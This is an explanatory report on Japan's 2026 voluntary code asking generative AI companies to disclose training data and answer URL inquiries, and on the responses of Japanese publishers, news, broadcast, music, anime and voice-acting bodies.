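# Reactions of creators and AI companies to Japan's 2026 code on disclosing AI training data

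## What the code asks of AI companies

Japan's Principles Code on intellectual property protection and transparency for generative AI (the code) makes three requests of companies whose AI systems produce text, images, music, programs or other content for people in Japan. The government adopted it on 25 August 2026. Principle 1 asks companies to publish an overview of their models, training data, crawlers (programs that automatically follow links and download web pages) and measures for protecting intellectual property. Principles 2 and 3 ask them to answer URL inquiries, which are questions from outsiders about whether a given web address was among the training data or its sources. Principle 2 covers inquiries from rights holders (people or companies with copyright or another protected interest in a work) who are in legal proceedings or preparing them. Principle 3 covers inquiries from users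 whose AI output resembles someone else's work.

The code is not legally binding. The adopted text is available in English in a provisional translation, the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency*. A company that accepts the code either carries out each principle or publishes its reason for not doing so. The drafters took this "comply or explain" method from corporate governance, where stewardship codes use it to guide institutional investors.

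The Japanese dispute is largely about disclosure because copyright law already settles much of the question of permission. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act lets anyone use a work without the owner's consent, to the extent necessary, for purposes other than enjoying the thoughts or feelings it expresses. The article lists data analysis as an example, and training an AI model generally qualifies, even when done for profit. The permission does not cover uses that also aim at enjoyment of the work's expression or that would unreasonably harm the copyright holder's interests. A rights holder who objects to training therefore has to argue about a particular use, which is hard to do without knowing whether the developer used the work, and the developer is the party most likely to know that.

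### How the code came about

A government study group on intellectual property rights in the AI era (the expert panel), which first met on 4 October 2023, drew up the code. It held seven meetings up to April 2024 and resumed on 24 October 2025, according to a news report on the first filings, *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず* (春夏冬, 2026). During that break, in May 2025, Japan enacted a law to promote AI research and use, and the code invokes the spirit of that law. The panel discussed a voluntary guideline on transparency in autumn 2025. It had a draft code by 12 December, according to the minutes in the Cabinet Office's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第10回）* (2025).

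The Cabinet Office's Intellectual Property Strategy Promotion Secretariat (the secretariat) drafted the code and invited public comment from 26 December 2025 to 26 January 2026. It received 2,161 opinions, including repeat submissions from the same people, and 99 of the senders were companies and organisations, according to the summary in the Cabinet Office's *パブリックコメントで寄せられた主な意見* (2026).

Two hearings followed in April. The Cabinet Office's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第11回）* (2026) lists the papers submitted for the first, on 21 April, by the newspaper publishers' association, the anti-piracy body CODA, the software industry group BSA and the Japan Intellectual Property Association, whose members are largely companies that hold patents and other rights. For the second, on 23 April, its *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第12回）* (2026) lists papers from book, magazine and digital publishers, commercial broadcasters, the Japanese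 and international record industry bodies, the signatories of a joint opinion on the draft, and the electronics industry association JEITA, whose paper went only to panel members. Everything these bodies wrote or said up to that point concerned the draft, which differed from the August text and still contained, for instance, an exception for open-source software that the secretariat later deleted.

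The panel approved the revised draft on 18 August in one hour, half the scheduled time. It left the remaining points of wording to its chair, Toshiya Watanabe, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第13回）* (2026). Jiji Press' headline that day, *Japan to Require AI Firms to Disclose Training Data* (2026), overstated what the code does. The code was adopted on 25 August. The secretariat began accepting notices from companies on 26 October, and five companies filed that day.

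### Which companies it covers

The code covers developers and providers. A developer builds a generative AI system and offers it to the public. A provider offers the public a service that includes such a system, such as an app that runs on another company's model. One firm is often both. Legal form is irrelevant, so an individual who releases a model can count as a developer. The Japanese text of the Cabinet Office's late draft, *生成ＡＩの適切な利活用等に向けた知的財産の保護及び透明性に関するプリンシプル・コード（仮称）（案）*, defines "the public" as an unspecified group of people or a large specified group, so a service open only to registered business customers can also fall under the code.

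The code also covers companies with no office in Japan if they offer their system or service to the Japanese market, which includes making it available to Japanese nationals. Under that wording, it covers the foreign makers of widely used chatbots on the same terms as a Tokyo start-up. The code is voluntary, however, so the government cannot force either to comply.

The code does not cover researchers who build systems without offering them to the public. It also generally does not cover contractors that do one part of the work, such as collecting data or training a model, and hand the result to the developer. In-house systems are excluded too. In the Cabinet Office's example, company A offers a general model to the public. Company B licenses it, adapts it with company C's data and delivers the result to C for C's own internal work. If the adapted system generates content only from C's data,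 B does not count as a developer or provider. C is not covered either, even when it offers the system to its own customers as a chatbot. The code still applies to A.

The code does cover a company that adapts a general model for a whole industry and sells it to several firms there, but the company is responsible only for what it has added. Among these industry-specific systems, the code exempts those that are very unlikely to produce infringing output, such as systems that almost always produce statistics or inferences to support a decision. At the 18 August meeting, a panel member, Tamura, suggested extending the exemption beyond single industries, with AI that controls physical machines in mind. According to the Cabinet Office minutes, the secretariat kept the limit because it feared that companies would use a broader exemption to avoid the code.

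### Principle 1: a public overview

Principle 1 is a standing disclosure that nobody has to request. The company puts it on its own website, where everyone can read it.

The first part is about the system. For each model, the company gives the name and version, release date and revision history, architecture, licences involved, terms of use and training method. It also states what types of training data it used and whether they came from its own crawling, private datasets from third parties, public datasets, synthetic (computer-generated) data or some other source. It does the same for material used in retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents as it answers. The company names its crawlers, gives their purpose and the period in which they collected data, and says whether it relied on anyone else's crawlers. Finally, it provides information on accountability, such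 as who in the company is responsible and what records let someone trace its decisions later.

In the second part, the company reports where it stands on a list of intellectual property measures. Those on data collection include avoiding pirate sites and respecting paywalls and robots.txt, the file that sets out what crawlers may collect from a website. The company should describe its practice separately for each user agent, the name a crawler uses to identify itself, and announce changes, because site owners need that name to block the crawler. It should also keep training logs for a certain time. The measures on output are filters against infringing content, watermarks or other marks of origin, and a warning to users not to use output that they think infringes someone's rights. The list also includes a written intellectual property policy, which the company reviews at least once a year,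 and a contact point for complaints.

The secretariat has published sample answers that indicate how much detail is enough. In the version it gave the panel on 18 August, the Cabinet Office's *生成ＡＩの適切な利活用等に向けた知的財産の保護及び透明性に関するプリンシプル・コード（仮称）（案） 概要開示対象事項 具体例*, the entry for data types reads "text, images, audio, video", and the entry for web crawling reads "carried out". For private datasets, the sample notes that the company obtained them under licence. The sample answers on crawlers are more specific, with a name and a starting date for each. In the only sample of an explanation in place of a disclosure, a company withholds the name of a firm that licensed it a model because the contract is confidential and the matter is central to its business.

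A newspaper or an illustrator would learn from such a disclosure which crawler to block from now on, but not whether the company had already collected their pages. Companies may publish more, and the code also asks everyone not to criticise a company immediately just because it has left some items out. A rights holder who wants an answer about a particular site has to use the other two principles.

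### Principle 2: inquiries from rights holders in legal proceedings

Under Principle 2, a company answers URL inquiries from people who are pursuing their rights through a lawsuit, mediation, out-of-court dispute resolution or another legal procedure, or preparing to do so, and from lawyers acting for them. The dispute must concern a creative work, such as film, music, literature, photography, manga, animation or games, or a program that delivers such works by computer. Creators who are curious or worried but have no proceedings in view cannot make an inquiry under this principle.

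The inquirer has to meet three conditions:

1. They give reasons that would lead the company to believe they are in proceedings or preparing them.
2. They state what they want the answer for and pledge to use it for nothing else.
3. They name the web address in question, or similar information, and explain why they are asking this company about it.

The company then says whether the data it used for training or validation (checking a model during development) contains that address. It only has to consult information that it can easily access and verify. If a provider runs its service on someone else's model and cannot answer, it names the model's developer, and the inquirer can ask there instead. The provisional English translation confusingly assigns this last duty to the "requesting party", but the Japanese draft of 18 August assigns it to the provider that receives the request.

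The inquiry covers websites rather than individual works. In the typical case in the code's detailed provisions, a creator who has posted work on website A finds AI output that is identical or similar to it. The creator sends the company the page's address and asks whether its crawlers targeted the *domain*, meaning the website as a whole, or whether it got data from there through third parties. A footnote adds that the inquiry is not meant to establish whether the work itself was in the data. According to the Cabinet Office minutes, panel member Okumura found the footnote hard to follow and asked on 18 August whether the point was simply to check for the address and not for similar content. The secretariat confirmed that it was. A "yes" means that the site was among the company's targets or sources, but an illustrator still doesn't know whether the company collected the drawings posted there.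 That leaves considerable uncertainty when the site is a platform with millions of pages.

Companies have considerable discretion in how they respond. They need not reveal trade secrets or information that bears on safety and security, although the code expects them first to consider the request seriously and talk to the inquirer. It sets no deadline beyond asking for a prompt answer within a reasonable period. To prevent abuse, a company may charge a fee or cap the number of requests, provided this does not discourage people from asking. It should preferably publish its policy for handling inquiries. If the company would be the opposing party in the proceedings, a note in the code lets it consider its litigation strategy when deciding how to respond. This concession is awkward because a rights holder who suspects a developer of unlawful training is likely to be preparing a case against that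 developer.

Principle 2 does not change the ordinary procedures of civil litigation. The text refers to two of them: written questions to the other party under Article 163 of the Code of Civil Procedure, and applications for an order to produce documents under Article 221.

### Principle 3: inquiries from users

Principle 3 lets people who have generated something with the company's system make the same kind of inquiry. In the code's example, a user of an image generator notices that the result is identical or similar to a picture on website B. The user sends the company the generated image, the prompt, the page's address and the reason for asking. The company says whether the domain was among its crawling targets or the sources of third-party data. As under Principle 2, a provider that cannot answer names the model's developer, and the same limits on trade secrets and easily accessible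 information apply.

The inquiry is for a user who wants to publish the image or use it in an advertisement and needs to judge whether that is safe. No legal dispute is required, but in exchange the user must make a stricter pledge. As under Principle 2, they must state their purpose and promise to use the answer only for that purpose. They must also promise not to use it for a lawsuit, mediation or out-of-court settlement procedure.

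The pledge also matters to rights holders. The wording of Principle 3 does not prevent an artist from prompting an image generator until it produces something close to one of her own drawings, and then asking as a user, without having to show that she is preparing a case. But she would have promised not to use the answer in any lawsuit, so to get an answer she could use in court, she would have to ask again under Principle 2 and meet its conditions.

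### Comply or explain, and the filing

A company can accept the code and still decline one or more of its principles if it explains why. Rights holders therefore cannot assume that a company that has accepted the code will answer a URL inquiry.

The code and its drafters set some standards for an explanation. A company that has no arrangements yet for handling inquiries under Principle 2 or 3 must say when it expects to have them. A company that cites a clause in its terms of service that overrides a principle must also explain why it included the clause. The same applies to a company that claims to carry out a principle but whose terms of service leave that commitment with no effect. If a company states that an answer is technically impossible and gives the necessary grounds, that is a valid explanation.

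A week before adoption, panel members asked the secretariat about the limits of this last rule, according to the Cabinet Office minutes. One, who spoke from the standpoint of start-ups, asked how far a small company could cite a lack of money. The secretariat replied that it could hardly accept cost alone, but that the necessary technology might be too expensive for most firms in practice, which each company would have to judge for itself. Another member asked whether "technically impossible" covered an answer that would make a company lose its technical lead over competitors. The secretariat said it did not, but that such a company can rely on the separate protection for trade secrets, which also counts as an explanation.

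To accept the code officially, a company first publishes a statement of acceptance on its website, explaining how it carries out each principle or why it does not. It then files a notice with the secretariat. The Cabinet Office's form, *生成ＡＩの適切な利活用等に向けた知的財産の保護及び透明性に関するプリンシプル・コードの受入れに係る届出様式*, asks for the company's name and representative, a contact person with telephone number and email address, and the address of the web page with the disclosure, but not for the disclosure itself. 春夏冬 reports that a company that has difficulty publishing on its own site can send its material to the Cabinet Office, which will put it online.

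The secretariat checks that the company is in business and that the page exists and includes the acceptance. It then puts the company's name and a link on a public list. It does not check whether the disclosure matches the code, and it will not answer third parties' questions about the disclosure. An artist who thinks a company's explanation falls short of the standards above can complain to the company or in public, but the secretariat will not rule on the complaint.

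Companies on the list should generally review their disclosures every year and announce any update. The government may revise the code, depending on how companies respond, how well it works in practice and what other countries do.

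## The case made by publishers, news organisations, broadcasters and record companies

The associations of Japan's publishers, newspapers, commercial broadcasters and record companies all supported the code. They made their fullest case before the government adopted it, in written consultation comments and at the April 2026 hearings. Their praise and complaints therefore concern the draft, not the text of 25 August.

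These bodies object that AI companies take their members' work without asking or paying, and say they have no good way of finding out which companies did so. None of them asked for a ban on AI training.

### The losses they describe

The associations of book, magazine and digital publishers told the panel on 23 April that AI developers, like human authors, need past works to learn from. According to the Cabinet Office minutes, they saw no further similarity, because a person has limited time and stamina, and forgets, while an AI system has almost no such limits. They said every work a system learns from joins one enormous pool, from which the system can produce large amounts of new material. They feared that if the public then stopped using the older works, the people who would have made new ones would lose their income. They gave no figures on lost sales.

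The Recording Industry Association of Japan (日本レコード協会, RIAJ) had raised a similar concern in legal terms two years earlier, in *「AI と著作権に関する考え方について（素案）」に関する意見* (2024), its comments on draft government guidance about AI and copyright. The 2018 amendment that introduced Article 30-4 rested on the view that using a work without enjoying its expression does not normally harm the owner. According to RIAJ, the discussions at the time did not anticipate that machine learning would quickly produce large numbers of competing works. It asked the government to interpret the article in a way that protects rights holders from harm they could not have foreseen.

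Newspapers and broadcasters are more worried about AI search, in which a service looks up articles and writes an answer from them. Many users are satisfied with the answer and never open the articles. The commercial broadcasters' association told the panel that this "zero-click search" hurts its members directly because they depend mainly on advertising. In its slides, which the Cabinet Office published, the association adds that training on paywalled articles damages news organisations that charge for part of their output. Broadcasters use this income to fund disaster coverage and investigative reporting. The newspaper association issued a statement devoted to AI search on 20 April, the day before its hearing.

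Disclosing training data would do little to address AI search, since a service can fetch or store an article without training a model on it. The newspaper association therefore asked the government to clarify that the code covers material companies store for AI search, including material from specialist data collectors. Principle 1 covers this material, but only in overview. It is less clear whether a newspaper can make a URL inquiry about it, since Principle 2 in the Cabinet Office draft of 18 August refers only to data used for training, validation "and so on".

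### Blocking crawlers, signing contracts and going to court

The newspaper association (日本新聞協会) has published statements on generative AI since May 2023. Its slides for the April hearing, *「生成AIの適切な利活用等に向けた知的財産の保護及び透明性に関するプリンシプル・コード」策定に対する意見* (2026), describe problems with each of the technical, contractual and legal ways to protect articles.

Site owners can use a robots.txt file to refuse crawlers. The Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association's *Statement on Protecting News Content in Generative AI* (June 2025) calls the file "an extremely effective aid" because it is easy for site owners to use and costs companies little to obey. According to the April slides, some companies ignore the file, conceal their crawler's user agent or disguise the crawler as something else, and some obtain the articles through another company. Some crawlers also collect pages for both ordinary search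 and AI search under a single control, so a newspaper that blocks one disappears from ordinary search results too.

A panel member, Tamura, took up the single-control problem at the hearing and suggested writing it into the code. The 18 August draft does not mention it or ask companies to run separate crawlers for search and AI.

Newspapers could also sell licences, but the association says they cannot see how AI companies use their articles and have far less bargaining power than the largest of these companies. A company that can collect articles for free also has little reason to buy a licence.

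Yomiuri sued the AI search company Perplexity on 7 August 2025, and Asahi and Nikkei followed on 26 August. That December, Mainichi, Sankei and the news agency Kyodo sent Perplexity letters of protest, and 48 of Kyodo's member companies issued a statement against it. On 21 April a panel member, Okada, asked whether the evidence procedures already available under Japanese law had proved inadequate in practice. According to the Cabinet Office minutes, the association mostly discussed the work done before a lawsuit. It said its members had spent a great deal of time and labour gathering and analysing evidence, and suspected many more companies than they had sued. Information disclosed under the code would help them decide which of these to pursue. The association did not answer Okada's other question, which was how far companies would cooperate with a voluntary code if even court procedures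 were not enough.

Narrowing down a list of suspected companies is a sensible use for the code, and the public overviews under Principle 1 may well help with it. Principle 2 is less suited to this, because the 18 August draft does not define "preparing" legal proceedings to include merely considering them, as the association wanted. A newspaper that suspects a dozen companies and expects to sue one of them may struggle to convince the other eleven that it is preparing a case.

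The publishers' associations made a related argument about individual authors. Some opponents of Principles 2 and 3 had called them unnecessary because no serious disputes had arisen. The associations replied that few people sue because a lawsuit is too great a burden for one rights holder, and that many have given up. They asked the government to keep both principles, and it did. But an author who has given up on suing will find it hard to use Principle 2, because she is not preparing any proceedings. Her best chance may be mediation or out-of-court dispute resolution, which also count as proceedings and usually cost less than a lawsuit.

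### Payment and the right to refuse

The publishers made the strongest demand on payment, telling the panel that AI companies should use content for training only under licence contracts. Their slides, 日本書籍出版協会・日本雑誌協会・デジタル出版者連盟's *生成AIの適切な利活用等に向けた知的財産の保護及び透明性に関するプリンシプル・コード（仮称）（案）について* (2026), were slightly softer, saying that prior agreement should be the rule, especially for commercial AI.

As evidence that such a market can work, the slides summarise a March 2026 report by the UK's Publishers Association. According to the report, publishers began licensing their data for text and data mining ten years ago, and the number selling AI licences should almost double during 2026. It describes licences for retrieval-augmented generation as an important and fast-growing part of the market, because a publisher can measure each use and charge for it, and the service can name its source.

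This is useful evidence that some AI companies will pay for some texts, but it comes from a trade body whose members sell the licences. The report's most specific forecast is that all the major academic publishers will take part. A publisher of Japanese novels has a different kind of product, and must sell it in a country where Article 30-4 generally permits training without a licence. The newspaper association's remark that companies have little reason to sign contracts applies there.

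No provision of the code calls for a company to buy a licence or pay anyone. The newspaper association hopes payment will follow indirectly. If newspapers and AI companies share information on how the companies use articles, they may find it easier to agree on a contract, which may save both sides the cost of inquiries.

The book publishers' association has started preparing for such deals. A working group is looking at AI clauses for the standard contract by which copyright owners grant publishers the right to publish. It is also working out how publishers should approach supplying their content to AI companies. The digital publishers' representative told the panel that one aim was to pass money on to authors.

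The bodies all support the code but differ on what should happen without a contract. The newspaper association takes consent as its starting point, both for training and for use in answers, and treats robots.txt as a way to express refusal. The publishers want prior agreement but also cite the opt-out in EU rules, which lets rights holders object to the use of their works on certain conditions. An opt-out gives rights holders much less than a licence requirement, because they have to take the step of objecting. The slides do not explain how prior agreement and an opt-out would work together.

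The broadcasters asked companies not to train on or retrieve material from websites whose owners have objected. They also called it a basic premise that developers get permission before using works if people may use the resulting AI to make things for enjoyment. Article 30-4 is more permissive and generally allows training even when people will enjoy the model's output.

Of these positions, the code is closest to an opt-out, since it favours crawlers that obey robots.txt and other machine-readable instructions. It does not mention objections written only in ordinary prose on a website.

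### How much companies should disclose

The broadcasters considered Principle 1's request for information on training data appropriate, but warned that purely formal answers would leave their concerns unresolved. The newspaper association wanted rights holders to be able to identify the datasets a company used. It also wanted URL inquiries to cover particular content, so that a newspaper could ask whether a given article was in the data. The code's footnote on Principle 2 rules this out by limiting the inquiry to the web address.

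RIAJ's requests were fairly modest. It asked the government to specify how and how often companies should record their training data, and how long they should keep the records. The code's request to keep training logs for a certain time is much vaguer. A footnote in the 18 August draft quotes existing government guidelines, which leave each company to consider the method, frequency and period. RIAJ also wanted companies to answer anyone with a legitimate reason for asking, such as obtaining a legal remedy or ensuring compliance with the law. Principle 2 covers only inquiries from people pursuing their own rights through legal proceedings.

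RIAJ's representative then presented the opinion of IFPI, which represents the record industry internationally. IFPI's requests are by far the most detailed. It wants enough transparency for rights holders to enforce their rights themselves, and it argues that knowing what a model was trained on also helps people check it for bias.

| What IFPI asked for | What the code provides |
|---|---|
| Artist, title and ISRC (the standard code that identifies a recording) | Types of data, such as "audio" |
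| The source address of training data, unless the company used everything on the domain | No public list; an answer about a named address under Principle 2 or 3 |
| The time at which the company acquired the data | The period in which a crawler collected data |
| Who runs each crawler and is responsible for it | The crawler's name or identifier, including those of third-party crawlers |
| Access to full records of training data for rights holders with a legitimate interest | An answer on whether the data include a named address, from information the company can easily access |
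| No fees and no limits on the number of requests | Both allowed, if they do not discourage people from asking |

Okada asked on 23 April whether any company abroad discloses this much, since industry bodies had told the panel that Japan's draft was already unusually strict. RIAJ's representative had just come from an international industry meeting where speakers cited a large technology company that treats such details as a normal part of disclosure. The representative preferred not to name the company and mentioned that record companies also have partnerships with such firms.

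The example is hard to assess without a name, and the partnerships may explain it. A company that receives recordings under a contract can get the artist, title and date with each file. A company that downloads audio from millions of web pages often doesn't have these details and would have to compile them. IFPI's case would be stronger with an example of a company that gets its audio this way.

### Trade secrets and technical excuses

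RIAJ warned most pointedly about trade secrets, which the draft did not require companies to disclose under any of its three principles. It feared that companies would use this to avoid disclosing anything of substance, making the code ineffective. Each company decides for itself what counts as a trade secret, and outsiders cannot see how it decides. RIAJ asked the government to consider the need to protect rights as well as business importance, and to work out item by item how much detail companies should give.

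On 18 August the government's secretariat told the panel that it had instead added safety and security information to what companies need not disclose, and had repeated the protection under each principle, according to the Cabinet Office minutes. Companies should still consider an inquiry seriously before they refuse, but they need not explain the decision in any detail, so RIAJ's worry about a black box still stands.

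The newspaper association (日本新聞協会) was less troubled by the exception. It even used it in its slides to argue for the code, pointing out that the overview calls for a reasonable amount of detail, that inquirers may use an answer only for their stated purpose, and that a company that would suffer real harm can explain why it is not answering. The association responded to the objection that answering inquiries costs money by saying that making them does too, so rights holders are unlikely to demand everything. That is plausible for a newspaper planning a lawsuit, but it depends on the conditions for an inquiry staying fairly strict, and the association wanted them as loose as possible.

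The association had been much less willing to accept technical limits in December 2025, when it commented on separate Cabinet Office guidelines on AI. Those guidelines asked for disclosure as far as technically possible, and the association wanted the words "technically possible" deleted. It argued that people already regard AI as a black box and that the test should be whether disclosure is necessary. The code's August draft gives technical limits more weight by adding the rule that accepts technical impossibility as an explanation.

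### Pirated copies, infringing output and fake news footage

On 23 April, the broadcasters raised concerns about lost visits, training on illegal uploads, weak protection against infringing output, and deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio).

The broadcasters' association, which had published a survey on illegal uploads the month before, told the panel that infringing copies of programmes circulate in large numbers on major platforms and social networks as well as on pirate sites, and that developers should exclude all of them from training. The code's item on avoiding pirate sites does little about dramas copied to legitimate video platforms, where a crawler would have to tell illegal uploads from lawful ones. In their slides, the publishers' associations (日本書籍出版協会・日本雑誌協会・デジタル出版者連盟) go further and ask companies to disclose how they checked their data for infringing copies, which no item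 in the code covers.

The broadcasters wanted companies to publish the specific measures they take against infringing output and to quickly remove any that appears, especially on sites within their own services. IFPI asked for mandatory and effective safeguards. Under the code, companies need only take such measures "as far as possible", and the August draft does not ask them to remove anything.

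The publishers also wanted limits on functions that let users train a model further on particular works, because people use these to imitate an artist's style. They wanted the AI company to share liability for an infringement with the user who typed the prompt, arguing that its system had assisted. The August draft contains neither measure, and a voluntary code could hardly create new liability.

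The broadcasters' concerns extend beyond copyright to deepfakes. After an earthquake in the San'in region, someone posted a fake video of the ground splitting open at the Tottori sand dunes, and broadcasters and the prefecture had to warn the public about it. People can also mistake fake disaster footage and fake clips of politicians for real news reports, which damages trust in broadcasters. They therefore support watermarks and C2PA, a technical standard for recording where content came from. RIAJ also wanted labels on AI-generated content, and asked the government to state that the code protects interests close to intellectual property, such as a performer's rights over their image and name.

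The code lists watermarks and C2PA as measures, but again only to be used "as far as possible". It does not name image or publicity rights, but Principle 2 covers "legally protected interests" in creative works. A singer might try to rely on that if an AI system copies a recorded performance.

### What they want if companies do not follow the code

All these bodies want foreign companies to follow the code on the same terms as Japanese ones, but they differ on what should come next. The newspaper association asked the government to press foreign companies, to use subsidy conditions as an incentive, and to consider legislation quickly if nothing improved. The broadcasters wanted to start with the code and revise it as problems appeared. RIAJ also favoured starting with the voluntary version, though its representative said it hoped for eventual obligations like those in the EU's AI Act. The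 book publishers saw no need to match the EU, because copyright law differs from country to country. IFPI wanted the code to be enforceable from the outset.

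## The case made by anime and manga bodies and by individual artists

Companies that make anime, manga and games want permission and payment, as the publishers do, but they became involved with the code through a dispute over AI output. On 30 September 2025 OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video-generating model, and users were soon posting clips that closely resembled Japanese animation. The Content Overseas Distribution Association (CODA) wrote to OpenAI four weeks after the launch, and drew on the talks that followed when it addressed the expert panel in April 2026.

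CODA dates from 2002, when the economy ministry and the Agency for Cultural Affairs called for a body to promote Japanese content abroad and fight piracy. Its members include Studio Ghibli and Bandai, according to Lacsina's *Studio Ghibli-backed group urge OpenAI to halt AI training on their content*.

### The Sora 2 letter

In a letter of 27 October 2025, CODA asked OpenAI, in its operation of Sora 2, not to train on members' works without permission and to respond sincerely to members' complaints about infringing videos. CODA explained in *OpenAI社に「Sora 2」の運用に関する要望書を提出* (2025) that it had found many videos that reproduced or closely resembled Japanese works, and concluded that OpenAI must have trained on those works. It argued that when a model reproduces particular works in this way, the copying during training may itself infringe copyright.

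CODA also objected to OpenAI's reported policy of leaving it to rights holders to opt out. It said that Japanese law generally requires users to get permission before using a work, and that they cannot escape liability by responding to objections afterwards.

The talks continued until 27 March 2026, when OpenAI told CODA that it was discontinuing Sora 2. CODA's *OpenAI社から「Sora2」サービス終了に関する報告を受領* (2026) presents the decision as a milestone in the association's own efforts, but OpenAI said it wanted to narrow its focus and free up staff and computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). CODA's notice mentions no promise to stop training on members' works, so the closure is weak evidence that a letter from a trade body can change how a company trains its models. CODA also warned that other companies were already offering similar services, and said it would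 investigate them in the 2026 financial year as part of a project for the economy ministry.

### What CODA told the panel

CODA's representative, Goto, told the panel on 21 April, four months before adoption, that dealing with American AI developers was like being a Little League team facing a Major League one, and that the other side would soon not even agree to play. According to the Cabinet Office minutes, CODA wanted the government to finish the code quickly and make it work on foreign companies. It also said it opposed technical progress only when it came without respect for creative work.

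CODA supported the code but doubted that foreign companies would follow it. In its written opinion for the hearing, *プリンシプル・コード（仮称）（案）に関する意見* (2026), CODA pointed out that the infringement problems so far had come from foreign services. Following a voluntary code costs money, so companies that ignore it could gain an advantage over those that comply. CODA asked for a system to monitor and evaluate compliance, and for incentives to comply. It did not ask for penalties straight away, because a law would take too long. Goto said the Japanese way was to start with a code and legislate if it ran into trouble.

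CODA's most interesting argument for disclosure concerns little-known works. To win an infringement case in Japan, a rights holder must show that the newer work both resembles the older one and relied on it. CODA wrote that reliance is seldom disputed for a famous work, because everyone knows what it looks like. But if an AI system produces something very close to an obscure drawing, the artist will find it extremely hard to prove that the developer used the drawing. Disclosure would at least give the artist a starting point for proving this. The argument is sensible, though disclosure would help individual creators more than the owners of Japan's best-known characters.

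CODA's other main request was about URL inquiries. When a rights holder names the address of an official website, CODA said, the company should treat it as identifying the work and check whether it had trained on any video containing that work. Otherwise a studio might ask about its own site and be told "no", even though the company had copied the same anime from a video platform, a social network or a pirate site. CODA also feared that companies would use the limit to "easily accessible" information as an excuse not to look.

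The example is realistic, since fans and pirates spread anime far beyond the studios' own pages. But checking for a work wherever it appears is a much larger job than checking for a web address, and the adopted code covers only address checks. A studio that wants a useful answer will have to find the unauthorised copies first and ask about their addresses.

### The argument about lookalike output

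CODA also told the panel that some foreign companies wrongly believe Article 30-4 makes all AI training in Japan lawful. CODA reads the article as not covering training that aims partly to let people enjoy a work's expression, and concludes that such training is itself illegal. Ueno, a panel member, objected that Japanese law may not apply to training done abroad.

CODA's reply did not settle this. It described tests of earlier AI services in which typing "Doraemon", the name of a famous cartoon cat, did not produce the character, but changing the prompt produced it repeatedly. CODA had also consulted Japanese lawyers about fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, and they doubted that the output qualified. The tests do show that a filter blocking only a character's name is a poor safeguard, which supports a complaint in CODA's written opinion that companies cite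 their technical safeguards to deny responsibility while the infringement continues.

CODA set out the argument more fully on 27 May 2026, still before adoption, in CODA's *生成AIサービスによる著作権侵害の現状と権利保護に関する声明* (2026). It asked AI companies to do three things:

1. Investigate whether their services produce images or video very similar to existing works, and prevent this in advance.
2. Stop training on CODA members' works without permission if the investigation or a complaint shows that such output is appearing.
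3. Respond sincerely to requests from rights holders.

The second request is narrower than the one in the Sora 2 letter, which asked OpenAI not to train on members' works at all without permission. Tying the request to lookalike output fits CODA's reading of Article 30-4 better, because CODA treats that output as evidence that the training had a forbidden purpose.

CODA reported that prompts unrelated to any particular work sometimes produced close copies, so users could take part in infringement without noticing. When CODA asked a service what an image showed, the service sometimes named the existing work. Well-known American works seemed less likely to appear, so CODA suspected that companies had taken measures to protect them. CODA concluded that if a service can recognise the connection to an existing work, the company should at least filter the output unless it has permission. It also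 rejected the defence that unpublished output is the user's private use, because the output comes from a service the company offers to the public.

The statement names no services and does not give the number of tests, so outsiders cannot judge how common any of this is. Publishing the comparison with American works would be especially useful, because it could show that companies can protect Japanese characters and have chosen not to. A service that names a character has evidently learned what it looks like, but this does not show which website the pictures came from, which is what a URL inquiry is about.

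After the code's adoption, CODA continued its general work on copyright. Its 3 September release, *文化放送「CODA presents 土岐隼一の あしたクリエイターになる君へ」公開録音＆セミナー開催報告* (2026), describes a seminar and public recording for its radio programme, which explains copyright to aspiring creators. The release is not about the code.

### Manga artists, animation studios and voice actors

The Japan Cartoonists Association, which had 3,958 regular members in September 2025, took a position on training data before there was a draft of the code. On 31 October 2025 it issued a joint statement, *生成AI時代の創作と権利のあり方に関する共同声明* (2025), with the Association of Japanese Animations, which represents the animation industry, and 17 companies, mostly manga publishers. The statement therefore combines the views of artists and the businesses that publish or adapt their work.

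The signatories welcomed generative AI but wanted AI companies to obtain the necessary permission for training and for generating and publishing material. They also asked for transparency about training data and fair payment when a rights holder agrees to a use. They argued that rights holders who don't know which works a system learned from struggle to check for infringement or to deal with people who maliciously damage a work's image or its creator's reputation. They wanted AI companies to ask for permission rather than wait for objections. OpenAI's chief executive had hinted on social media that Sora 2 would switch to this approach, but the signatories could not confirm that it was company policy.

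The code partly meets the joint statement's request for transparency but none of its other requests. The statement does not discuss Article 30-4, which is the main obstacle to its demand for permission before training.

Voice actors have a different problem, because an AI system can copy a voice without repeating any recorded line. In November 2024, before the code, the Japan Actors Union and two associations of talent and voice-acting agencies published *生成AIに関する音声業界三団体の主張*. They asked producers not to use AI voices in animation or in dubbing foreign films. For other uses, they wanted the performer's consent to training and use, and a label on the result.

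Since the code was adopted, performers' groups have also pursued the issue through unfair competition law. *生成AIによる「声・肖像」の無断利用、現行法の限界について議論* (杉本穂高, 2026) reported on 15 September that the actors' union, a group of voice actors and two industry associations had submitted papers to an economy ministry subcommittee on unfair competition. The papers and discussion covered the limits of current law, estimates of the damage, and how to decide whether two voices are similar. This route may be more promising for voice actors than the code, because disclosing "audio" as a type of training data does not reveal whose voice a company used.

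### What individuals wrote in the consultation

Individual artists could comment on the draft in the public consultation that ended in January 2026. Individuals submitted all but 99 of the 2,161 opinions, though not all of these individuals were artists, since anyone could comment.

The Cabinet Office summary quotes no one by name and gives no count for any opinion, so an entry may stand for one comment or for hundreds. The secretariat told the panel that it had selected the main opinions and shortened them to make their point clear. One slide lists a demand that the government suspend AI services until they properly explain why they are not following a principle, directly above a warning that the code would overburden Japanese AI companies and make them less competitive.

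One commenter thought that many creators had closed or moved their social media accounts, or deleted their posts, to keep AI companies from training on their work, and called it deeply unfair that people should have to leave the places meant for showing their art. The summary gives no figure for how many had done so. The reaction is understandable, because a website's operator can use robots.txt to turn crawlers away and Google-Extended to refuse Google uses such as training, but an illustrator who posts on someone else's platform does not control those settings. Deleting a drawing keeps it from later crawlers, though not from a company that has already collected it.

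Another commenter described people who generate close imitations of a particular illustrator's work to damage the illustrator's reputation. Anyone can do this at the press of a button, the commenter wrote, while an individual can afford only limited legal help. Others argued, as the publishers later did, that AI training is unlike human learning. Some wanted payment and penalties because, they said, generative AI could do nothing without the works it learned from.

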